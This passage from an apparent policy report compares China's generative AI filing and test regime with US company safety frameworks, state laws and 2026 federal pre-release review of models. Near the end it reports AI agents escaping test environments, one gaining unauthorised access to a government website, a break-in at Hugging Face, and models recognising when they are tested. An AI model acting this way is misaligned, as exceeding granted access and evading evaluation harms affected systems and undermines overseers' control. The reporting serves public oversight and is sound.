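Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a safety assessment and file their algorithms (translation by Mok, 2024, in *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*). The filed services include general chatbots, an office-software assistant and Apple's AI functions for its devices in China, so regulators read the phrase broadly.

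Whether a service needs a full filing or only registration depends mainly on who controls the model. According to Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (2026), a guide from a company that sells help with filing, a provider needs a full filing if it trained the model, runs an open-source model itself or has altered a model's weights. An application that directly calls a filed model can usually register instead, but one that calls a foreign model that hasn't been filed in China generally cannot.

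### The filing procedure

The Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, describes six steps:

1. The company contacts its provincial CAC office and gets the filing form.
2. It gathers the documents, including the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules its data annotators followed, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It tests the service itself and writes a safety assessment report.
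4. It submits everything to the provincial office with two kinds of test account, one with its extra content filters switched on and one without, so officials can see what the model produces by itself.
5. The provincial office reads the documents and runs its own tests. If the service fails, the company must correct the documents or adjust the model and try again. If it passes, the office forwards the case to the national CAC.
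6. The CAC reviews the documents again and makes its own technical assessment. A company that fails at this stage has to file afresh, while one that passes receives a filing number.

The separate algorithm filing adds a self-assessment of the algorithm's safety. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call the combination "dual filing".

Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). Sabio says that a full filing can take several months, especially if officials ask for repeated tests, and has no guaranteed time limit. Companies often lose time because the product doesn't match its paperwork, for instance when a filter described in the safety report doesn't work in the test account.

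### The tests and their pass marks

The technical baseline is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. The figures below come from *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

| What is tested | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Random sample | No more than 5 percent illegal or "unhealthy" content |
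| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images | At least 96 percent acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10 percent of the data | At least 98 percent acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked once by people and once by software | 1,000 questions each time | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95 percent |
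| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses no more than 5 percent |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 types of risk listed in the standard. The last test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse every sensitive question. The questions the model should answer cover China's political system, history and national heroes, among other subjects.

The company builds its own question banks within set limits. The main bank needs at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of 17 political and discrimination risks and 20 for each of the other 14. The pass mark applies to the total, so a model can do very badly on one risk and still pass. If 20 of 2,000 questions cover a risk, a model that gets all of them wrong loses about one percentage point out of the ten it is allowed to lose. The refusal bank needs at least 500 questions, with at least 20 for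 each of the 17 risks. A model that answered every forbidden question about one of those risks could still refuse 96 percent of the total.

Such gaps may be tolerable for insults or falsehoods, but not for instructions that could help someone kill thousands of people.

### Why filing amounts to approval

The Chinese word for filing, *beian*, ordinarily means that a company informs an authority. Under the CAC's older rules on recommendation algorithms, for example, a provider must file within ten working days of starting its service. Article 17 refers back to those rules, so on paper generative AI seems to need little more than notification.

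In practice, officials at two levels test the service and can reject it. In a 2026 analysis of how the authorities enforce the rules, 高 describes filing and registration as steps to complete before a product operates. This report therefore classifies a full filing as full approval.

Distributors help enforce the rules. On July 31, 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services because they lacked the permits to operate in China, according to 解 and 赵's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). The store cited earlier rules on synthetic media. Live products must now display the name and number of the filed or registered model they use, so stores and inspectors can spot products that lack them.

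Many companies still launch AI services without permission. In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against misuse of AI, with failure to file or register among its first targets. According to 高, the first phase dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, about nine times the number of services and applications filed or registered by the end of June. The 14,000 include products with other violations, so they are not a count of unfiled services, but the size of the gap suggests that the official lists cover only part of the market.

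### The growth of the lower tier

The latest figures come from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Earlier figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Sabio and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

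| Date | Services filed nationally | Applications registered locally |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 30, 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 31, 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

These figures show that a government can review many AI products before release, though, as ABC Color points out, they don't count models or companies. In the first ten months of 2026 the CAC completed about 50 filings a month, up from 37 a month in 2025. But checking chatbot answers is much easier to do at that rate than testing whether a model could help design a weapon.

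Registrations are growing faster than filings, and made up 63 percent of new approvals in September and October, compared with 43 percent in 2025. The local office decides on registrations. It is a government body with no tie to the applicant, unlike local biosafety committees, which are set up by the institutions they review.

A provincial office's independence is limited, though, because local governments also compete to attract AI companies. Beijing advertises its lead in Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026), which reported over 200 filed models and 147 registered applications in January. The city offers "one-on-one" guidance to companies that want to file. In November it registered another 106 applications in a single notice, according to a headline on Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). National review is a check on provincial offices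 that are too eager to approve full filings, but registrations have no equivalent.

### What an application inherits

A company that registers an application does not submit a safety assessment report, according to the Guangzhou guide. The company relies on the assessment of the filed model that the application uses. The local office mainly needs to know who runs the application, what it does, which model it calls, and how the company will handle content, privacy and complaints.

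This saves a lot of repeated work, since testing the same model's political answers for each of 50 shopping apps would add little. The inheritance is also direct because the application must call a filed model, whereas a medical device cleared by equivalence can rely on an older device that itself relied on another. But an application can differ from its model in ways the original tests did not cover.

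**Tools and autonomy.** If a travel company connected a filed model to a browser, a payment system and its customers' email, it would probably only have to register, because 高 distinguishes plugins, prompts and links to a company's own documents from changes to the model's weights. The original tests measured whether the model gave acceptable answers, so they don't show whether a malicious web page could make the assistant send money to a thief. Officials may try the application through a test account. Under the standard, providers should watch for malicious inputs, but there is no pass mark for what a model does with tools.

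Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals as well as teach it new skills. The rules set no numerical threshold for how much fine-tuning turns an application into a new model. 高 suggests considering whether the weights have changed, whether the model's abilities have changed materially, and whether the company now controls the model independently. The company makes the initial judgement, and 高 warns against presenting an independent model as a simple connection to someone else's.

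**Updates.** A filed model may change after an application built on it registers. The standard requires providers to repeat their in-house safety assessment after an important update, and some changes also require an amended filing. In September and October 2026 the CAC recorded changed filing information for only one of the more than 1,100 services on its list. Some updates may not have affected the filed information, but developers revise models so often that they probably released most new versions on the basis of their own assessments. An application may therefore rely on test results from a version of the model that has since been replaced.

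### What the tests leave out

Eight of the 31 risks fall under "socialist core values", a heading that covers subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern harm to other people's rights, including their health and privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

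None of the categories names biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A question about making a pathogen might count as "endangering national security", but a company could fill that category entirely with political questions.

The standard's predecessor, from February 2024, did name such dangers. In CSET's translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), it told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to focus on the risk that people would use AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no test or pass mark for these risks, and the main text of the 2025 standard drops the instruction.

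In *Cybersecurity Technology*, CSET judged an earlier draft of the new standard to be mainly about stopping content the Communist Party finds objectionable. It also doubts how far officials can enforce the stricter parts of the final version, given the fierce competition between Chinese developers. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax helped draft the standard, alongside universities and government institutes, and have to pass its tests. These companies know the technology, but they also have a reason to keep the pass marks low enough for them to meet.

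*Research on the Standardization Development Status, Challenges, and Countermeasures* (郑, 张 and 张, 2025), a Chinese review of work in China and abroad, concludes that standards for generative AI are at an early stage and that there are clearly too few for the technology and its applications. The shortage of application standards is a particular problem for the lower tier, where the application is the only new thing to examine.

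### Moves towards frontier risks

Since 2025 the Chinese authorities have paid more attention to severe risks, mostly outside the filing system. Version 2.0 of the national AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025, discusses loss of control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is guidance that companies don't have to satisfy before a launch. In October 2025, an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI that covers ethics and risk assessment, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*.

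Draft ethics rules from August 2025 come closer to creating a new approval tier. They list types of AI research and development that would need a second review by experts after an initial ethics review, including work on highly autonomous decision systems. Autonomy would therefore trigger closer scrutiny, which it does not under the filing rules. The list also includes systems for steering public opinion, an older concern.

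The CAC has added categories to the filing system by product type. It now announces services that run on phones separately, and etnet's *網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案* (2026) lists Honor's YOYO Claw and Xiaomi's miclaw among them. Rules on AI that simulates human personalities took effect in July 2026. They impose safety duties from deployment until the service closes, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). China's planning agency promised the same month to speed up work on a general AI law, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

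Publishing a model's weights is a separate matter, because the Interim Measures regulate services to the public in China. In October 2026, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registrations to release models openly and license them abroad, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. MiniMax said it had registered with the commerce ministry under the rules on technology exports. A week earlier, the government had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models and agents, and promised simpler procedures for open-source releases. A Chinese developer may therefore need clearance before it publishes weights. The clearance is meant to keep sensitive technology in the country, and the commerce ministry does not test whether the model is dangerous.

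## Company safety frameworks and the US state laws built on them

California's law on frontier models, which inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, lets developers test their own models and decide whether to release them, whereas Chinese officials test a new chatbot before the public may use it. The California law requires a large developer to write and publish its own safety framework. The state can fine the developer for breaking that framework, so the law's protection depends on what the developer chose to promise.

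### How developers sort their own models

Most frameworks list a few dangerous abilities, set a threshold for each, and name the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" capability if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model and while it is developing a Critical one. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide whether to accept them. Google DeepMind has a similar system of "Critical Capability Levels".

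These thresholds serve the same purpose as the Energy Department's hazard categories, except that the company defines the categories, chooses the tests and interprets the results.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is one of the most detailed frameworks. The version that took effect on July 8, 2026, has four thresholds.

| Threshold | When a model reaches it | What Anthropic plans to do |
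|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | It could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Filter dangerous requests, vet users who need exemptions, look for ways around the filters, protect the model against theft |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | It could replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses |
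| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it so heavily that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Publish its abilities, its tendencies, the monitoring and the overall risk |
| Automated research | It could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at up to five times their cost, or automation has doubled the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, and pursue much stronger security |

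### From testing to release

Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 against these thresholds before launch, then released the model in two forms. The general public got Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Vetted users could get Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards in those fields.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, a company employee, approves the relevant development and release decisions and rules on how to interpret the policy. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report that weighs the risks of its models against their benefits. Anthropic's own experts draft the report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. They then send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors.

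A report needs approval from the board and the Trust only if it relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are dangerous anyway. This exception is sensible because a company could use that argument to justify almost any release.

The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the Trust asks for it, or when the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the published version omits information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, which is stricter than the rule for Brazil's dam auditors. They receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, but Anthropic doesn't have to wait for their comments before releasing a model.

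### Deciding whether a model has crossed the line

The automated research threshold leaves a company considerable judgement over its own classification. Suppose developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, a ninefold gain overall. Under Anthropic's definition, doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, a gain of about 81 times. Anthropic must then judge whether automation, rather than extra staff or chips, plausibly caused much of the increase.

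In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and that Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold of two by July 15, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in such an estimate, so Anthropic could have defended either answer.

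On November 10, Anthropic told investors in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had seen current models do. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both findings can be true. But the policy requires outside review when a model crosses the threshold, and the new finding is about a trend, so the Responsible Scaling Officer could decide that the requirement does not yet apply.

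Anthropic deserves credit for declaring the threshold met before the evidence was complete. It had also admitted to investors that it had not noticed a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But outsiders can't check the new finding, because Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind it. It told METR to leave out details that might help rivals go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check.

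### What the state laws add

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, applies from January 2027.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have revenue above $500 million a year | The same |
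| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days to the Office of Emergency Services | Report within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois has since passed its own law. According to the American Enterprise Institute study *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states' laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

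Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also cover how the company chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. When the developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months it normally sends the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. The developer may not make materially false statements about these risks, and the law protects certain employees who report dangers.

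SB 53 doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Suppose one developer promises to stop training if its safeguards fail, and another promises only to "consider appropriate measures". If both carry on after a failure, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. This gives developers a legal reason to promise less. A developer can also rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

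Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a Frontier Compliance Framework and keeps its more ambitious goals in a separate document, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, has criticised the compliance framework for being weaker and for having no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Keeping two documents is legal, and Anthropic could reasonably argue that a company will experiment more freely with commitments it can't be taken to court over. That is also a good reason not to treat the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as the document that binds the company.

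The penalties are small relative to the companies' revenue. A developer with revenue of $50 billion a year earns enough to pay California's maximum fine in about ten minutes. A lawsuit by the state would also take up the developer's time and damage its reputation, but the fine alone would hardly affect a decision about a major release.

### The Joint Commitment and the planned standards body

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the commitment's "four layers of controls and audits". Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and have an internal team make sure the monitoring works. It will also have an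 outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls, and an independent board committee receive the reports and see that problems get fixed.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding". It creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency, and it doesn't specify who the auditors will be or what they must test, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Auditors would check only whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", so they could approve controls that work as designed but are too weak for the model.

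Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, that could supply the missing standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were acting without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), the body would set practical benchmarks for the companies' public promises and help developers test models before release, but the companies have not decided whether it should assess models itself.

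The idea grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as a model. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* describes FINRA as the self-regulatory body that oversees US brokers. FINRA is strong because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join it and because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The comparison leaves out both features. Without them, a developer that disliked the AI body's standards could leave or never join. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

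Rivals also worry that the largest developers will write rules to suit themselves. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel". According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted exemptions from competition law while lobbying for regulation.

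### How well companies have kept their promises

Published findings on compliance are scarce and come mostly from the companies. In a 2024 review still on its website, Anthropic (2026) listed its own shortfalls during the policy's first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days late, which hardly matters. More seriously, some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and such tests can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that the shortfalls posed minimal risk. It began tracking the gaps in its tests and lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

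Anthropic now commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were safe.

Companies have also loosened their frameworks just as the requirements were about to constrain them. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released the first model covered by that standard. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

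The biggest change came with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on February 24, 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next risk level. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with goals that the company grades itself on and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

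Anthropic may be right about the effect of pausing alone, but every developer can make the same argument about the others, so voluntary frameworks can weaken step by step even if no company wants them to. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion in the policy, writing that third parties should probably judge all frontier developers' safety arguments.

Voluntary restraint has still had some effects. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because its abilities had increased so much, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. OpenAI cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns at the end of September. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out the steps that Anthropic, which he runs, was taking to slow down. One step was to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according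 to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. That is a substantial delay when the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. These decisions suggest that companies don't always put release first, but nobody could have forced the companies to make them.

### Models that acted on real systems

The incidents disclosed in 2026 are the strongest evidence against relying on companies' own controls. According to Fladgate, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed by the end of September that models had escaped their test environments, in some cases reaching live systems. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. Australia's prime minister made the incident public on September 23. Days later, OpenAI disclosed further incidents involving US federal agencies.

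Fladgate also cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had gone beyond what independent evaluators considered acceptable. The problem was therefore not confined to one faulty test. Working out how often agents misbehave would also require the number of tasks they performed, and companies that look harder find more incidents.

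OpenAI staff reportedly raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the July break-in at Hugging Face. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report, based on company emails, that the concerns went unheeded and that executives pressed for faster testing. OpenAI now faces a class action over the break-in. In October 2026, an outside review found gaps in a leading company's monitoring of its own AI systems.

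Many of these incidents may fall outside California's reporting duty. SB 53 mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, along with models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that enters a statistics website and hurts nobody might not qualify. The law would then leave out near misses that a regulator needs to see before something worse happens, the same mistake MMS made with small blowouts before Macondo.

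### Employees who object

Self-certification also depends on employees who can object without losing their jobs. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. It also promises not to impose contracts that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

Raising concerns inside the company may not be enough. Boeing's representatives shared their doubts about MCAS only with colleagues, and the FAA never heard them. SB 53 protects covered employees who report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but private evaluators aren't on its list of recipients.

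### How independent the outside checks are

Outside evaluators could make up for some of these weaknesses, but the companies control their access. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous biological abilities, got four business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model instead of the agreed five, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Evaluators often need at least 20 business days, according to a voluntary standard that several of them have adopted.

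Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that refuses a rushed test may get no access.

Evaluators have conflicts of interest too. In September 2026 Anthropic gave staff from the consulting firm Accenture employee-like access to evaluate it, but Accenture also works with another part of the company to promote its products. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but has disclosed that free use of their models and access to unreleased ones give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. The field has only a few dozen organisations, so evaluators with the right skills and no ties to the companies are hard to find.

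According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in established industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. The paper proposes four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit of a single system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. The higher levels matter more as models learn to recognise tests. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models that think someone is watching.

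### The case for binding companies to their own rules

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the best defence of SB 53. Governments can lock in bad rules by acting too early, or leave the public exposed by waiting. SB 53 lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards, and requires them to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use to write better rules later. Company frameworks can also change within weeks, much faster than a statute.

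Several members of the study's writing and advisory groups helped shape this policy or have since joined the companies it covers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, co-led the California report that first proposed the approach and now works at Anthropic. The study nonetheless argues that California needs to go further than SB 53, with better ways to assess models, fuller information about serious incidents and a response to AI that fully automates AI research.

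Supporters also argue that a public promise has legal force of its own. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the FTC could punish companies that break the Joint Commitment, since federal law forbids deceptive business practices. This would work best for specific promises, because it is easier to prove that a company never hired an auditor than that its controls were not "robust". Cato asks who would define "robust", whether a good audit would protect a company from prosecution, and what would happen to a new developer that never signed. Trump did not include the FTC when he listed the agencies that could act against misuse of the models.

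*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, raises the most important objection to the law's "trust but verify" approach, which is that it has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state attorney general. California can fine a developer that breaks its framework, but only after learning of the violation, whereas the AI Office in Brussels can demand access to a model and test it.

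## United States, 2026: federal review of models before release

California can fine a developer for violating the developer's own safety framework, but it cannot stop a release. No federal statute requires approval for AI models. Even so, in June 2026 the federal government took two of Anthropic's models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a launch. Both happened within four weeks of an executive order in which President Trump ruled out using the order's review process to license AI models.

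### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on June 2, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities". It also required them to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials.

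The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get early use of the model, and help choose those partners. The order sets no limit on how long the public may then have to wait.

Trump had refused to sign an order with a longer review. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft allowed 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. PBS reports that Trump cancelled the signing because he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Developers often release new models every few months, so a 90-day review could have delayed a model until its successor was nearly ready.

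The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers joined Anthropic in trying to break Fable's safeguards.

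Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 pm on June 12, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed by a nonprofit in a later lawsuit, alleges that the company had ninety minutes to comply and that the department had never used this power to control access to an AI model.

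The letter did not explain the danger. According to Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit code, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the shutdown kept very little from attackers that they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders check it.

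On June 26, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often. It had also promised the government computing power for joint research and early access to important new models.

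Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, so it is hard to tell what standard the old ones had failed. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Another developer could not tell from that explanation whether its own model would pass.

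### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. It had judged the model to be below the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its own framework. OpenAI said such a government process should not "become the long-term default", but called the preview the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

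OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the partners, about 20 companies. OpenAI's account describes notification, whereas having to wait for officials to approve each company would be much closer to a licence.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8 that a White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". GPT-5.6 went on general release on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

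The official was right about the law, as the FAA was when it said it had never let manufacturers certify their own aircraft. In practice, OpenAI wanted an open launch, officials asked it to wait, and it launched after they finished testing. OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its best models in an evening. Much as with China's *beian*, companies did more than the formal rules required.

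### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their deadline at the start of August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4 the White House briefed invited companies and told them it would not publish the framework.

Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, which relies on people briefed at the meetings. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Models under review must stay in high-security storage, with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several offices take part in the review, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible.

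Late submission makes the tests more relevant to the product customers will use, but it misses risks that arise earlier. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July were still in internal testing, so a review just before release would have come too late.

The framework also excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, even though the government could not switch one off as it did Fable 5. The exclusion is easier to defend while open models are less capable than the best closed ones, but an open model released today may match the closed models that worried officials a few months ago.

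Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that some companies outside the meetings may not volunteer because they know too little about the process. In September, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

Protect Democracy requested the framework under freedom of information law on August 7 and sued on September 1. On October 30 the government answered that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, dated July 31 (Bot Mutiny, *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework*, 2026). It argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". In August, an official had defended the secrecy by saying that being unclassified "doesn't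 mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The government's list of withheld records includes 28 messages to AI companies, sent between June 25 and September 17, that name the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. This is strong evidence that officials were approving individual customers, and that they began more than a month before the framework was finished.

### Later models

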